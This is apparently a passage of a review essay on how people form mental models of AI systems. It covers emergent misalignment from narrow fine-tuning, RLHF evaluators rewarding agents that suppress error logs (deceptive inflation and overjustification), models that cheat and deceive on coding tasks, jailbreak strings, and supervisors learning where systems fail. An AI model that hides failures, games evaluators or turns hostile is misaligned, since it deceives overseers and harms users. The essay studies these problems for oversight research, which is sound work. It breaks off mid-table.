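An explanation that seems obvious after an experiment may not have helped anyone predict the result. According to Evans's announcement, quoted in the blog post *on emergent misalignment*, Betley and colleagues checked for this before publishing. They gave researchers who did not know the results a long list of real findings mixed with other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real findings highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

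This was a good way to avoid hindsight, and the result is some evidence against the view that reasoning about character makes such effects easy to foresee. The idea that language models simulate characters had been around for about three years. Either few of these researchers applied it, or they did not trust it enough to expect such extreme answers. We can't tell which from the survey, because the researchers reported how surprising they found the results, not how they had formed their expectations. Someone might also have expected the assistant to be generally unreliable and still have been surprised that it praised Hitler.

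After publication, some people said they had expected the result. An AI researcher who posts as Roon said it did not surprise him, because chatbots draw on characters from pre-training. Another commentator, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted it but was still surprised. But *on emergent misalignment* points out that he had predicted only that changing some of a model's preferences would change others unpredictably. Yudkowsky, who had warned against empathic inference, wrote that he would not have predicted the result.

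It is also unclear whether the persona account implies this result. Most insecure code comes from programmers who are careless or badly trained, and few of them are malicious. If the model had become incompetent but stayed friendly, a supporter of the account could have said that this was what to expect from such a programmer. In the example above, if careless and malicious assistants were equally likely to produce the flaws, a careless assistant would remain 19 times as likely as a malicious one, however many flawed programs the model saw.

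The reply is that the flaws in the training data do not look like ordinary carelessness. One of the account's authors estimated that about a sixth of the examples gave everyone full access to a file for no apparent reason. That makes malice more likely, but careless programmers also do this to clear error messages. The account therefore predicts emergent misalignment only if one also judges that the writer of such code is probably malicious, and people could reasonably have disagreed about that beforehand.

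A later experiment by Betley and colleagues is stronger evidence for the account. They trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states. A writer who uses those names probably does come from that period, so the opposite result would probably have counted against the account.

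This experiment also helps in judging rival explanations. Yudkowsky suggested that GPT-4o had learned a single distinction between good and bad, which the training on insecure code reversed. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a proposal by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment is a more stable solution for a model to learn than misbehaviour confined to one task. Either proposal could explain the hostile answers without appealing to a character, but they do little to explain the results with birds.

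Researchers could test whether reasoning about people would have helped by showing the 6,000 examples to two groups who have not heard of the result. They could tell one group that a new employee wrote the code and the other that a language model did, then ask both to predict what the writer would say about unrelated subjects. If the first group's predictions were closer to the model's real answers, reasoning about people would have helped.

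### Tests and criticisms from 2026

Several newer studies support the claim that post-training builds on characters the model has already learned. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found patterns of internal activity early in pre-training that correspond to character traits and could still be used to steer the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that models encode emotion in text equally well before and after post-training.

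*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to give a model a better character during pre-training. At the end of pre-training, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training had linked the character to the assistant's role. An overseer therefore cannot infer how an assistant will behave just from its training on stories about admirable AIs.

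Vetter and colleagues tested the account more directly. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features behind emergent misalignment. Many were about villains and domination. They turned some of these documents into answers to made-up requests and trained models on them. For comparison, they had GPT-4o mini write new requests and answers on the same subjects.

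| Training material for Gemma 3 27B | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents about villains and similar subjects | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| AI-written answers based on those documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| AI-written answers based on random documents | 4.0% | Similar |

The first two rates of misaligned answers are the highest for their materials, and the third is from the same training settings as the second. The human-written documents mostly made the model incoherent, so it is hard to say what character it had learned, if any. The failure may still fit the persona account, because someone who writes a fan page about a villain is usually not a villain. But it shows that hostile material in the training data is not enough to predict a hostile assistant. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the AI-written answers may work by linking a character from pre-training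 to the assistant's role.

Imagining a malicious person is also a poor way to predict which harmful things a model will do. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and found that models with nearly identical overall rates could differ substantially in which kinds they showed. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. When they trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models became more deceptive but gave no misaligned answers on the main test. Anthropic's cheating model, however, expressed a desire for world domination. Someone who expected these models to behave like human cheats would have been right about Anthropic's model but only partly right about Wang and colleagues' models.

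Thinking of a model as a person also gives a poor idea of how often it will misbehave and how long a change in its behavior will last. The model that recommended antifreeze refused to give a recipe for napalm, and most of its answers were harmless. GPT-4o mini, trained on the same insecure code, showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked for answers involving code. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misaligned answers from one model by training it on about 120 examples of secure code, whereas few employers would trust a human saboteur again after 120 good programs.

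Marks and colleagues can explain some of this. They describe training as changing how likely the model is to enact each of many possible characters, and it may enact a different one each time, which fits the inconsistency well. But an overseer cannot work out how likely each character is by thinking about people. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. This activity may be a better guide, though most overseers have no access to it.

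*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment is. Its experiments reproduced the effect but suggest that some of it may come from superficial features of the training data and from how researchers measure it. The usual test is narrow. In Vetter and colleagues' version, a model answers eight questions 30 times each, and another language model grades the answers. These criticisms weaken claims about exact rates more than the basic finding, which several teams have reproduced in different models.

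### Human intentions and unhuman mistakes

Assistants also do things that no person would. Marks and colleagues discuss three kinds of example.

- **Strange mistakes.** Models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letter R in "strawberry".
- **Self-contradiction.** Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly worked out in its reasoning text that it was. It then answered no, and corrected itself in the next line.
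- **Meaningless strings.** Researchers have used automated searches to find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

They answer that the Assistant's intentions are humanlike, but the language model can't always carry them out. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know the right temperature. Similarly, a model that can't count the letters in a word can't write a character who can. They suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5 was combining two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one knowledgeable and the other inclined to answer "no" to simple sums as if they were trick questions. They compare the gibberish to what an author might write when drunk.

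This distinction suggests that an overseer should predict what an assistant will try to do by asking what a person would try to do, and predict whether it will succeed by looking at evidence of its uneven ability. For example, Summer Yue's agent was still trying to tidy her inbox when it deleted her mail.

However, if defenders of the theory count humanlike behaviour as evidence for it and dismiss strange behaviour as bad execution, no behaviour can count against it. Stich and Nichols made much the same objection to Heal's restriction of simulation to rational processes.

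Marks and colleagues name one kind of observation that would count against their view. If the wrong boiling point were part of a coded message from the author to readers, the character's words would serve the author's purpose rather than the character's. Such a case is hard to recognise because a single wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacked the ability or was pursuing some other goal.

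Patterns of errors would be more informative. Mistakes of execution should become rarer as models become more capable, and they should not consistently serve any goal. If an agent's accounting errors always hid its cheating, and hid it better as the model improved, poor execution would be a bad explanation. Even then, a supporter could say the Assistant was a dishonest character. To rule that out, researchers would have to say in advance how such a character would behave elsewhere.

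The explanation of the gibberish is easier to test. Marks and colleagues note that researchers search for strings that make the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here's". After that opening, the model continues as a compliant character would. If this is the whole explanation, adding the string should make little difference when researchers write the opening words themselves.

### Agency outside the character

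The largest open question is whether the Assistant's goals are the only ones that affect what an AI system does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the language model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves those goals. People often draw this as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the language model is like the operating system of a computer running a simulation. It has no goals of its own, and any goals in its output belong to the simulated characters.

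Post-training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice, a character who knows what happened and lies about it. Or it could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system would deceive its users although neither character was lying, and an overseer who looked for signs of dishonesty in either character would find none.

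One experiment shows that post-training also affects what a model writes in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, Claude would calculate a probability with dice, and if it landed tails, Claude would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. They then had the model continue the user's message instead of replying to it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the result that led to the task Claude preferred, while the same model before post-training was usually close to even between the two results.

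This could mean that the language model has acquired preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's preferences have influenced the other characters it writes. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence settles which. They expect that much more post-training could allow more goals that belong to no character, although they had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers substantially increased post-training. If such goals exist, someone who understood the Assistant's character perfectly could still mispredict what the system will do.

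## How evaluators' beliefs about an AI shape its training

Post-training uses people's judgments of an AI assistant to change how it behaves. A wrong mental model may therefore lead an evaluator to mispredict the assistant, and her mistakes can also affect what it learns to do.

### From comparisons to rewards

In the usual form of RLHF, an evaluator sees two outputs from a model, or two records of an agent at work, and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, so that its scores predict which output evaluators will pick. They then use reinforcement learning to train the original model to produce outputs that score highly.

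To get from choices to scores, developers have to assume something about how people choose. The standard assumption is a logistic rule:

*probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))*

β (beta) measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better output. If β is 1, she picks A 50% of the time when the two are equally good, 73% of the time when A is one point better, and 88% of the time when it is two points better. Conversely, if evaluators prefer A 88% of the time, A must be about two points better. Enough comparisons determine every score except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which output is best.

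Training on human feedback depends on evaluators knowing what they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment by Dario Amodei and colleagues in which a simulated robot hand had to learn to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding it. Users of current assistants have a similar problem when they rate an answer without seeing the web pages it is based on, or approve an agent's work without reading thousands of lines of logs.

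Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, keep the logistic rule but replace the true value of each output with the value the evaluator expects, given what she believes about the parts she cannot see:

*apparent value = the sum, over everything the AI might have done, of (the probability she gives it × its value)*

If a developer assumes that evaluators saw everything, the reward model will score how good the AI's work looks to them. Reinforcement learning then produces the AI whose work looks best to the evaluators.

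### A hidden error

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs graphics drivers. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics chip for general computing. If it tries, it can either suppress error messages or let them appear in the log, which is all the evaluator sees.

| What happens | Value | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent installs the drivers and stops | 1 | Drivers installed |
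| It installs both | 11 | Drivers and CUDA installed |
| CUDA fails and the error appears | −4 | Drivers installed, CUDA error |
| CUDA fails and the agent suppresses the error | −5 | Drivers installed |

A concealed failure leaves the same log as a clean run in which the agent stopped after the drivers. If an evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, she will value the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5), or −2, which is two points better than a failure the agent admits. If β is 1, she will then prefer the concealed failure 88% of the time, compared with 27% if she had seen everything.

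This can happen even if the evaluator isn't gullible. Concealing a failure looks better than admitting it whenever she thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the run was clean.

Training fixes the AI's strategy before anyone knows whether CUDA will install. In case A below, the installation works half the time, and when the evaluator reads the ambiguous log, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the run was clean. In case B, the installation works one time in ten, and she puts that chance at only 10%.

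| Strategy | True value (A) | Apparent value (A) | True value (B) | Apparent value (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case A, the best strategy is to try CUDA and show any errors, but training selects the strategy that suppresses them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The selected strategy looks better to evaluators than the best one does, and they overestimate it by more on average.

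In case B, the agent should stop after the drivers. But to this evaluator, stopping looks like a concealed failure, so training selects an attempt that will probably fail and whose only benefit is showing that the agent has hidden nothing. This is called *overjustification*. Evaluators underestimate the selected strategy less than the best one, even though it is worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he has done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

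Making evaluators more suspicious can therefore replace one failure with the other. Trust also causes problems when success leaves no trace. In a second example, a successful installation adds nothing to the log unless the agent asks for a long report, which the user does not want. The installation works half the time, and the report carries a one-point penalty. If evaluators think there is more than a 30% chance that the agent succeeded without logging anything, the agent does best in training by skipping the job. Below 30%, it does best by producing the unwanted report.

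### What the result depends on

Lang and colleagues prove that if training selects a strategy that is not truly the best, and would not have selected the best one, the selected strategy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, evaluators who follow the logistic rule, and a view of events that does not vary at random. Real people do not calculate expected values as neatly as the logistic rule assumes, and Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic. They expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice, which is reasonable but unproven.

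Both failures can occur even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive or know what the evaluator thinks. An agent that randomly tries both ways of handling errors will drift towards whichever earns more reward.

These failures require the evaluator to be wrong about the agent. If she knew exactly how it tends to behave and reasoned perfectly, she would judge its strategy correctly on average even without seeing everything. But training can make a sensible belief wrong. In case A, the evaluator's 50% may have been a fair estimate at the start. Once the agent always tries CUDA and suppresses errors, a log that shows only the drivers always means a concealed failure. If she noticed this and updated her estimate, new comparisons would stop rewarding concealment. The theory assumes fixed beliefs, so it does not describe how quickly that would happen.

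### Correcting for what evaluators believe

The simplest remedy is to show evaluators more. This takes a lot of work for long tasks, and some extra information helps less than it seems to, since people who read a model's reasoning text are bad at telling which parts of it mattered. Lang and colleagues also consider changing how developers interpret evaluators' choices instead. A developer who knew what evaluators believed could look for values that explain the evaluators' choices given those beliefs.

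Sometimes several sets of values explain the evaluator's choices equally well. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to suppress errors. From the evaluator's choices, a learner can therefore infer only an average of the values she places on success with and without suppression, weighted by her beliefs. The learner could assign a very high value to success with suppression and a low one to success without it, and still predict every choice correctly. Training on those values would again teach the agent to suppress errors.

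Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated settings. Ordinary RLHF missed the best strategy in all four. The corrected version found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because the evaluator's choices had not determined the values. They also proved that when the choices do determine the values, a small enough mistake about the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the result. The evaluator was simulated, and the developer knew its beliefs exactly, which would never be true of a person.

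### Belief models

Nobody who reads a log assigns a probability to every possible sequence of commands. In their later paper, Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. Their *belief model* has four parts: a list of features, how strongly each is really present in each thing the AI might do, how strongly the evaluator believes each is present given what she sees, and any limits on what she could value. Her values are a set of weights, one for each feature:

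*true value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its weight)*

*her rating = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its weight)*

The developer knows the ratings and the belief model, and has to work out the weights.

A simplified version of one of their examples, with invented numbers, shows when this is possible. Suppose an evaluator gives a valid program 5 points and takes off 8 for a security flaw. If she misses every flaw, she rates every valid program 5, however much she dislikes flaws. Her ratings would fit a weight of +8 as well as −8, and a developer who picked +8 would train the AI to write insecure code.

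Now suppose she also sees program B, which is valid but has a flaw she notices. She rates it −3, which reveals that she gives the flaw a weight of −8. The developer can then rescore program A at −3 too, although she rated it 5 and still does not know about its flaw.

An evaluator's feedback can identify her true values even when some of her beliefs are wrong. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the feedback determines the true value of everything the AI might do. One sufficient condition is that the actual features of every possible behaviour can be built by adding and subtracting the combinations of features she believes she has seen. To meet it, she has to notice each kind of problem sometimes, though not every time, and in behaviours whose other features vary enough. If she spots security flaws only in programs that are equally badly formatted, it is impossible to tell from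 her ratings whether she dislikes the flaws or the formatting.

Knowledge about an evaluator's values can make up for missing observations. In another example, a child rates stories. If we already know that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, we can work out the four weights behind her ratings from three stories instead of four.

### When the developer's model is not the evaluator's

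A developer will never know an evaluator's real list of features, so Lang and Forré ask when a different belief model can be used instead. One model *covers* another if, for every set of values the second allows, the first can reproduce both the true value of everything the AI might do and all the feedback. If the developer's model is complete and covers the evaluator's real one, any weights that fit the evaluator's feedback give the right values.

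In their example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button when directly above it. The evaluator sees the grid from one side, so she can't always tell whether the hand is above the button or in front of it. She doesn't care about the grid's orientation, only where the hand is relative to the button. The developer's model lists every position separately, though she doesn't think that way, but it requires positions that differ only by a rotation or reflection to have the same value. This model covers hers, and her feedback is enough to determine the values. Without that requirement, the model would still cover hers, but different sets of values would fit the same feedback. Allowing more possibilities makes a model more likely to include the correct one, but makes the feedback less likely to identify it.

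For real systems, Lang and Forré propose using a large AI model's internal activity as the list of features. There is some reason to think this could work, since sparse autoencoders already find features in that activity that people recognise. The developer would need two versions of the model:

1. One version imitates the evaluator. It processes only what she saw, and the developer fits weights on its internal activity that predict her ratings.
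2. The other is as capable as possible. It processes everything the AI did, and the developer applies the same weights to its internal activity to score the behaviour.

Imitating the evaluator is the most speculative part of the proposal, as Lang and Forré acknowledge. If the evaluator lacks only information, the developer can show the same model only what she saw. If she also lacks skill, the model must also miss what she would miss. They suggest telling it to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of it.

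Each of these could fail in a way that resembles the curse of knowledge. A model told to think like an evaluator may write what she would write while its internal activity still represents the security flaw. The developer would then see a high rating alongside an active "flaw" feature and conclude that the evaluator doesn't mind flaws. An earlier version of the model might not have the same blind spots as the evaluator.

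If a developer has a model that detects the flaw, telling the evaluator about it would be better than using the proposal, wherever that is possible. The proposal is for cases where the information is somewhere in the model's internal activity but nobody can reliably get it out in words.

The paper contains no experiments. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that belief models need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which does not work for open-ended tasks. This is fair criticism of the 2024 method, but the later proposal uses a model's internal activity partly to avoid this manual step. In Li, Liu and colleagues' experiments with small agents, rewarding only visible results sharply increased hidden rule-breaking, which supports the warning behind both papers.

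### Where evaluators' beliefs come from

Lang and colleagues describe how an ideal evaluator would form her beliefs. She starts with a mental model of the agent, an idea of how it is likely to behave, and revises it as she sees more. The mathematics works for any starting model and does not explain where people get theirs.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators' beliefs about an agent affect their comparisons. The beliefs it studied were about what the agent will be able to do later, not what it may have hidden. For example, a road along a cliff edge is the quickest route for a car that drives perfectly, but an evaluator who expects the car to make mistakes should prefer a longer, safer route.

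In one study, participants compared 15 pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair was faster and left less room for error. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Those who saw the crash had a slightly stronger preference for cautious driving than those who saw good driving. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely than the other to be the more cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

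The researchers recruited 259 people but analysed only 46 per group after attention checks and balancing. They used only answers given with extreme confidence. Seeing a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general. However, participants who saw the crash wrote less favourably about the car's own skills, though the study does not show that this opinion changed their choices.

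Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators typical examples of what the current system does. Their simulations mostly support matching evaluators' beliefs to the agent's ability. When a simulated agent made a random move 30% or 50% of the time, it learned most from evaluators who expected that rate. When it did so 10% of the time, however, it did better with evaluators who assumed it was perfect.

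They suggest that beliefs about an agent may come from its current behaviour, from experience with similar agents, or from a guess about the best that such agents can do. Where this information is incomplete, evaluators may also imagine how a person would have produced the same output. The evidence on self-projection makes this plausible, but this study did not test it. If so, evaluators would probably give too much credit to runs with no visible errors, because most people who hand in a clean log have not suppressed the errors. Someone who believes that "AI cheats" would make the opposite mistake and reward agents for proving that they did not cheat.

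Researchers could find out by showing people the log from the CUDA example and asking how likely a concealed failure is. They could tell some participants that an employee did the work, others that an AI agent did, and others that the agent had been rewarded for logs without errors. Asking participants whether they would ever suppress the errors themselves would help separate self-projection from beliefs about AI. The estimates would also show whether real evaluators put the chance of a clean run above one in six, the point at which hiding an error starts to benefit the agent. Neither existing study shows this, because Lang and colleagues simulated their evaluators and Dandekar and colleagues recorded choices between clips.

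## How supervisors learn where a system fails, and what helps them

An evaluator who compares outputs during training influences how a system will behave. A supervisor of a finished system usually doesn't have this influence, but she may see hundreds of its results and can learn from them where it goes wrong.

A supervisor has to learn what Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the system's *error boundary*, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Formally, it is a function that returns "true" for each input the system gets right and "false" for each one it gets wrong. The supervisor's mental model is her own version of this function. It can be wrong because she has seen only some of the possible inputs, or because she and the system have different information. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take his pills,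 while the program advising her has only his medical record.

### Learning an error boundary

Bansal and colleagues studied this with an online game. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours pass along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin judges whether each one is defective. The player can accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that works out the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16, and pressing the button earns nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays only when

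*4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, or p > 80%.*

Players could not judge the objects themselves, because the game randomly determined what counted as defective. To earn money, they had to learn when Marvin was wrong.

In one game, Marvin failed on small circles. The player lost money on a small red circle and started overriding Marvin on those, but kept accepting its verdicts on small blue ones. After several more losses, she learned that Marvin failed on the blue ones too. Then she made a mistake on another red one, and finally worked out that colour didn't matter. From about the 45th object, she made few mistakes.

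She could not have discovered this by imagining being Marvin, because small circles are no harder for a person to judge. She guessed a rule and revised it when it failed, as Gopnik and Meltzoff think children do with their theories of the mind. People can evidently learn to predict a machine by theory alone, at least when they find out immediately whether each prediction was right.

Players learned some error boundaries better than others. They earned more when Marvin's errors followed one rule, such as "red and square", than when the errors followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They earned less when the objects had more features, which gave players more possible rules to consider. Their scores rose when a single rule was more detailed, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific.

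The consistency of Marvin's failures also affected how well players learned. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on any others. Players still learned, and the share who made the best choice rose towards 100%. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15% of the rest, and the share stayed close to 50%.

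The payments may explain part of that failure. Accepting Marvin's verdict on an object outside the rule was now worth 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 1 cent on average, instead of 4. A player who gave up and always pressed the button lost very little, so some players may have understood Marvin fairly well but thought accepting its verdicts wasn't worth the risk. The better results probably somewhat overstate how well people do, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove those who weren't trying.

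A language model resembles the version that players could not learn. Its errors are partly random, and even very good models sometimes get one of four nearly identical questions wrong. Its errors may also be too rare to learn from. A supervisor who carefully checks 100 answers from a system that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of finding no errors. In most jobs, nobody tells her right away when she has accepted a wrong answer.

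Researchers still know little about how people learn different kinds of boundary between where a system works and where it fails. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared patterns of AI error.

### When an update moves the boundary

What a supervisor has learned about a system may stop being true when the developer updates it. Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate update can make the human and the AI perform worse together if the new version fails where the human had learned to trust the old one. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) therefore explores ways to keep updates compatible with users' expectations.

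An example with invented numbers and the payments from the game shows how this happens. Suppose that 20% of objects are small circles, half of them red, and another 10% are red squares. The old Marvin fails on all small circles, and the user has learned to override it there. The developer can choose between two updates that are equally accurate:

| Version | Accuracy | User's earnings per object at first | Earnings once she knows the new boundary |
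|---|---|---|---|
| Old Marvin: fails on small circles | 80% | – | 3.2 cents |
| Update A: fails on red squares | 90% | 1.2 cents | 3.6 cents |
| Update B: fails on small red circles | 90% | 3.2 cents | 3.6 cents |

After update A, the user keeps overriding Marvin on small circles, where it is now right, and accepting its answers on red squares, where it is now wrong. She earns 1.2 cents per object (0.7 × 4 − 0.1 × 16). If she takes 40 objects to learn the new boundary, she earns 80 cents less than she would have with the old version. After that she earns 0.4 cents more per object, so she needs another 200 objects to make up the difference. If the developer replaces Marvin again before then, update A will have cost her money.

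Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Compatibility is 87.5% for update A and 100% for update B. They recommend training new versions to avoid errors on cases where users have learned to trust the system. This can lower accuracy somewhat, which seems worthwhile when users would otherwise often have to relearn where the system fails, but not when they will keep the new version for years.

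The average error rates that developers and testers publish do not show whether an update is compatible, meaning that it does not fail on tasks where the older version succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests, but someone who supervised the older model also needs to know whether the newer one cheats on any tasks where the older one did not.

### Surprises in the cockpit

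Airline pilots had a similar problem decades earlier. An aircraft's automatic flight system has many modes, such as holding an altitude or climbing at a set speed, and it responds differently in each. A pilot makes a mode error when she does what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes the US airlines' trade association calling for action against "commonly occurring" mode errors.

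Earl Wiener observed crews when airlines were first introducing cockpit automation. Pilots wanted to know what the automation was doing, why it was doing it, how they had got into their current situation, and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods (1993) studied pilots' mental models of one such system, the flight management system. They found that pilots could handle routine tasks well and still have gaps in their understanding that appeared only in unusual situations. Pilots also lost track of the mode when the system changed it without a direct command.

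*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, which draws on a series of these studies, raises the question of whether such surprises are small independent glitches or evidence of a deeper problem. A deeper problem seems more likely, because the same thing can happen with systems unrelated to aircraft. Compaction worked like a mode change for Summer Yue's agent. Weeks of practice on a small inbox could not have prepared her for it, just as routine flights did not reveal the gaps in pilots' knowledge.

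In some ways pilots are better off than people who supervise AI agents. Airlines train pilots on a particular type of aircraft, which they may then fly for years, and the cockpit displays the current mode. A supervisor whose company changes models every few months gets no list of modes, and may have to start learning a new model before she has seen the unusual situations that would expose gaps in her understanding of the old one.

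### Predicting an AI and predicting a person

Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human control redressed* that people can control an AI effectively only if they can predict it well enough. A supervisor who cannot foresee a malfunction will not step in before it does harm. To decide how much predictability is enough, they propose comparing the AI with a person doing the same job. An AI that is harder to predict than that person will also be harder to control.

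In one experiment, 119 students each tried 30 landings in a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. They then watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human. Each recording stopped between half and three-quarters of the way through, and the students predicted whether the landing would succeed. The AI and the human succeeded equally often but flew differently. The human usually steadied the ship above the flags and came down between them, whereas the AI tended to land outside the flags and slide the ship across the ground. Only one of the two groups of students knew whether the AI or the human was flying.

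| Correct predictions | AI's landings | Human's landings |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings, pilot known | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed landings, pilot known | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successful landings, pilot not known | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failed landings, pilot not known | 57.5% | 66.2% |

Students were right about roughly 58% of the AI's landings and 67% of the human's. Kandul and colleagues point out that both figures are better than a coin toss. But 60% of the landings succeeded, so predicting "success" every time would have been slightly more accurate for the AI than the students' predictions were. The students got no feedback during this stage, so they could not learn how often landings succeeded or what the AI's unusual approach usually led to.

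They also did not notice that the AI was harder to predict. When asked how many predictions they had got right, they gave about the same number for the AI as for the human. This is worrying because a supervisor who made the same mistake would have no reason to watch the AI more closely than she would watch a person.

Knowing who was flying made no difference, so beliefs about AI as a category cannot explain the gap. The AI's unfamiliar way of flying probably explains it. This would fit if students made predictions by simulation, since they could more easily imagine completing a landing they would have attempted themselves. It would fit equally well if they relied on a theory, because someone who believes that a ship outside the flags is in trouble will also misjudge the AI.

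If students were simulating, those who flew better should arguably have predicted the human better, but they did not. For every 10 points higher a student's own success rate was, she estimated her prediction accuracy about 2 points higher, but she was no more accurate. This is weak evidence against simulation, because the students landed in only 10.5% of their own attempts and most never landed at all. The result is more useful to employers, since it suggests they should not assume that an expert at a task can foresee an AI's failures at it, or rely on her confidence that she can.

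The experiment involved one simple game and one kind of AI, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other systems. Supervisors can also prevent harm without predicting what a system will do, for example by approving each email before an agent deletes it. Kandul and colleagues do not conclude that humans should replace AI, and they accept that an AI's better performance may sometimes justify using it even though it is less predictable.

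### Knowing how a system works

In some fields, supervisors do better when someone explains the system to them. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) reports that drivers who understand how adaptive cruise control works are better at overriding it when it is unsafe than drivers who know only how to operate it.

Rismani and colleagues tested whether the same is true of an AI writing assistant. They asked 48 people with little experience of such tools to write a job application letter in about 20 minutes. The assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text, and the researchers had secretly added a spelling or grammar mistake to two of every five. Half had watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, for instance that a language model writes a list of suggestions and the software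 filters them.

The longer video taught people more about the system. But those who watched it wrote letters with more language errors and accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. They also found the assistant easier to use. Raters judged the two groups' letters about equal in relevance, flow and tone.

The researchers suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant may have trusted it too much. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Only 42% of those who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. The researchers found no sign that this explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but a study of 48 people could easily miss such an effect. People may also have been more tired after the longer video. In an earlier pilot study with eight people, the result went the other way. Faulty suggestions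 made up 11% of those accepted by people who knew how the system worked, and 22% of those accepted by the others.

Neither video taught people where the assistant failed, and there was no pattern to learn because the software added mistakes to suggestions at random. Most participants noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes, but they could only catch them by reading each suggestion carefully. The study is therefore stronger evidence that explaining a mechanism doesn't make people check more carefully, and weaker evidence that it makes them worse at predicting errors. The drivers' knowledge was probably more useful because they knew which situations would make the cruise control do something unsafe.

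### Available, compact and aligned

Popowski and colleagues tested how well people predict 25 algorithms for ranking political posts. They make the strong theoretical claim that people predict an algorithm accurately if and only if three conditions hold. The concept it uses must be *available*, meaning it comes readily to mind, and *compact*, meaning people can think of it as one idea. The algorithm must also be *aligned* with the person, meaning both apply the concept in the same way.

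The conditions correspond to three steps in forming and using a mental model. To predict correctly what a system will do in a new case, a person has to recognise what the system is responding to, combine this into a model, and apply the model to that case.

The researchers included several algorithms for every combination of conditions. These are some examples:

| What the algorithm ranked posts by | Condition it failed |
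|---|---|
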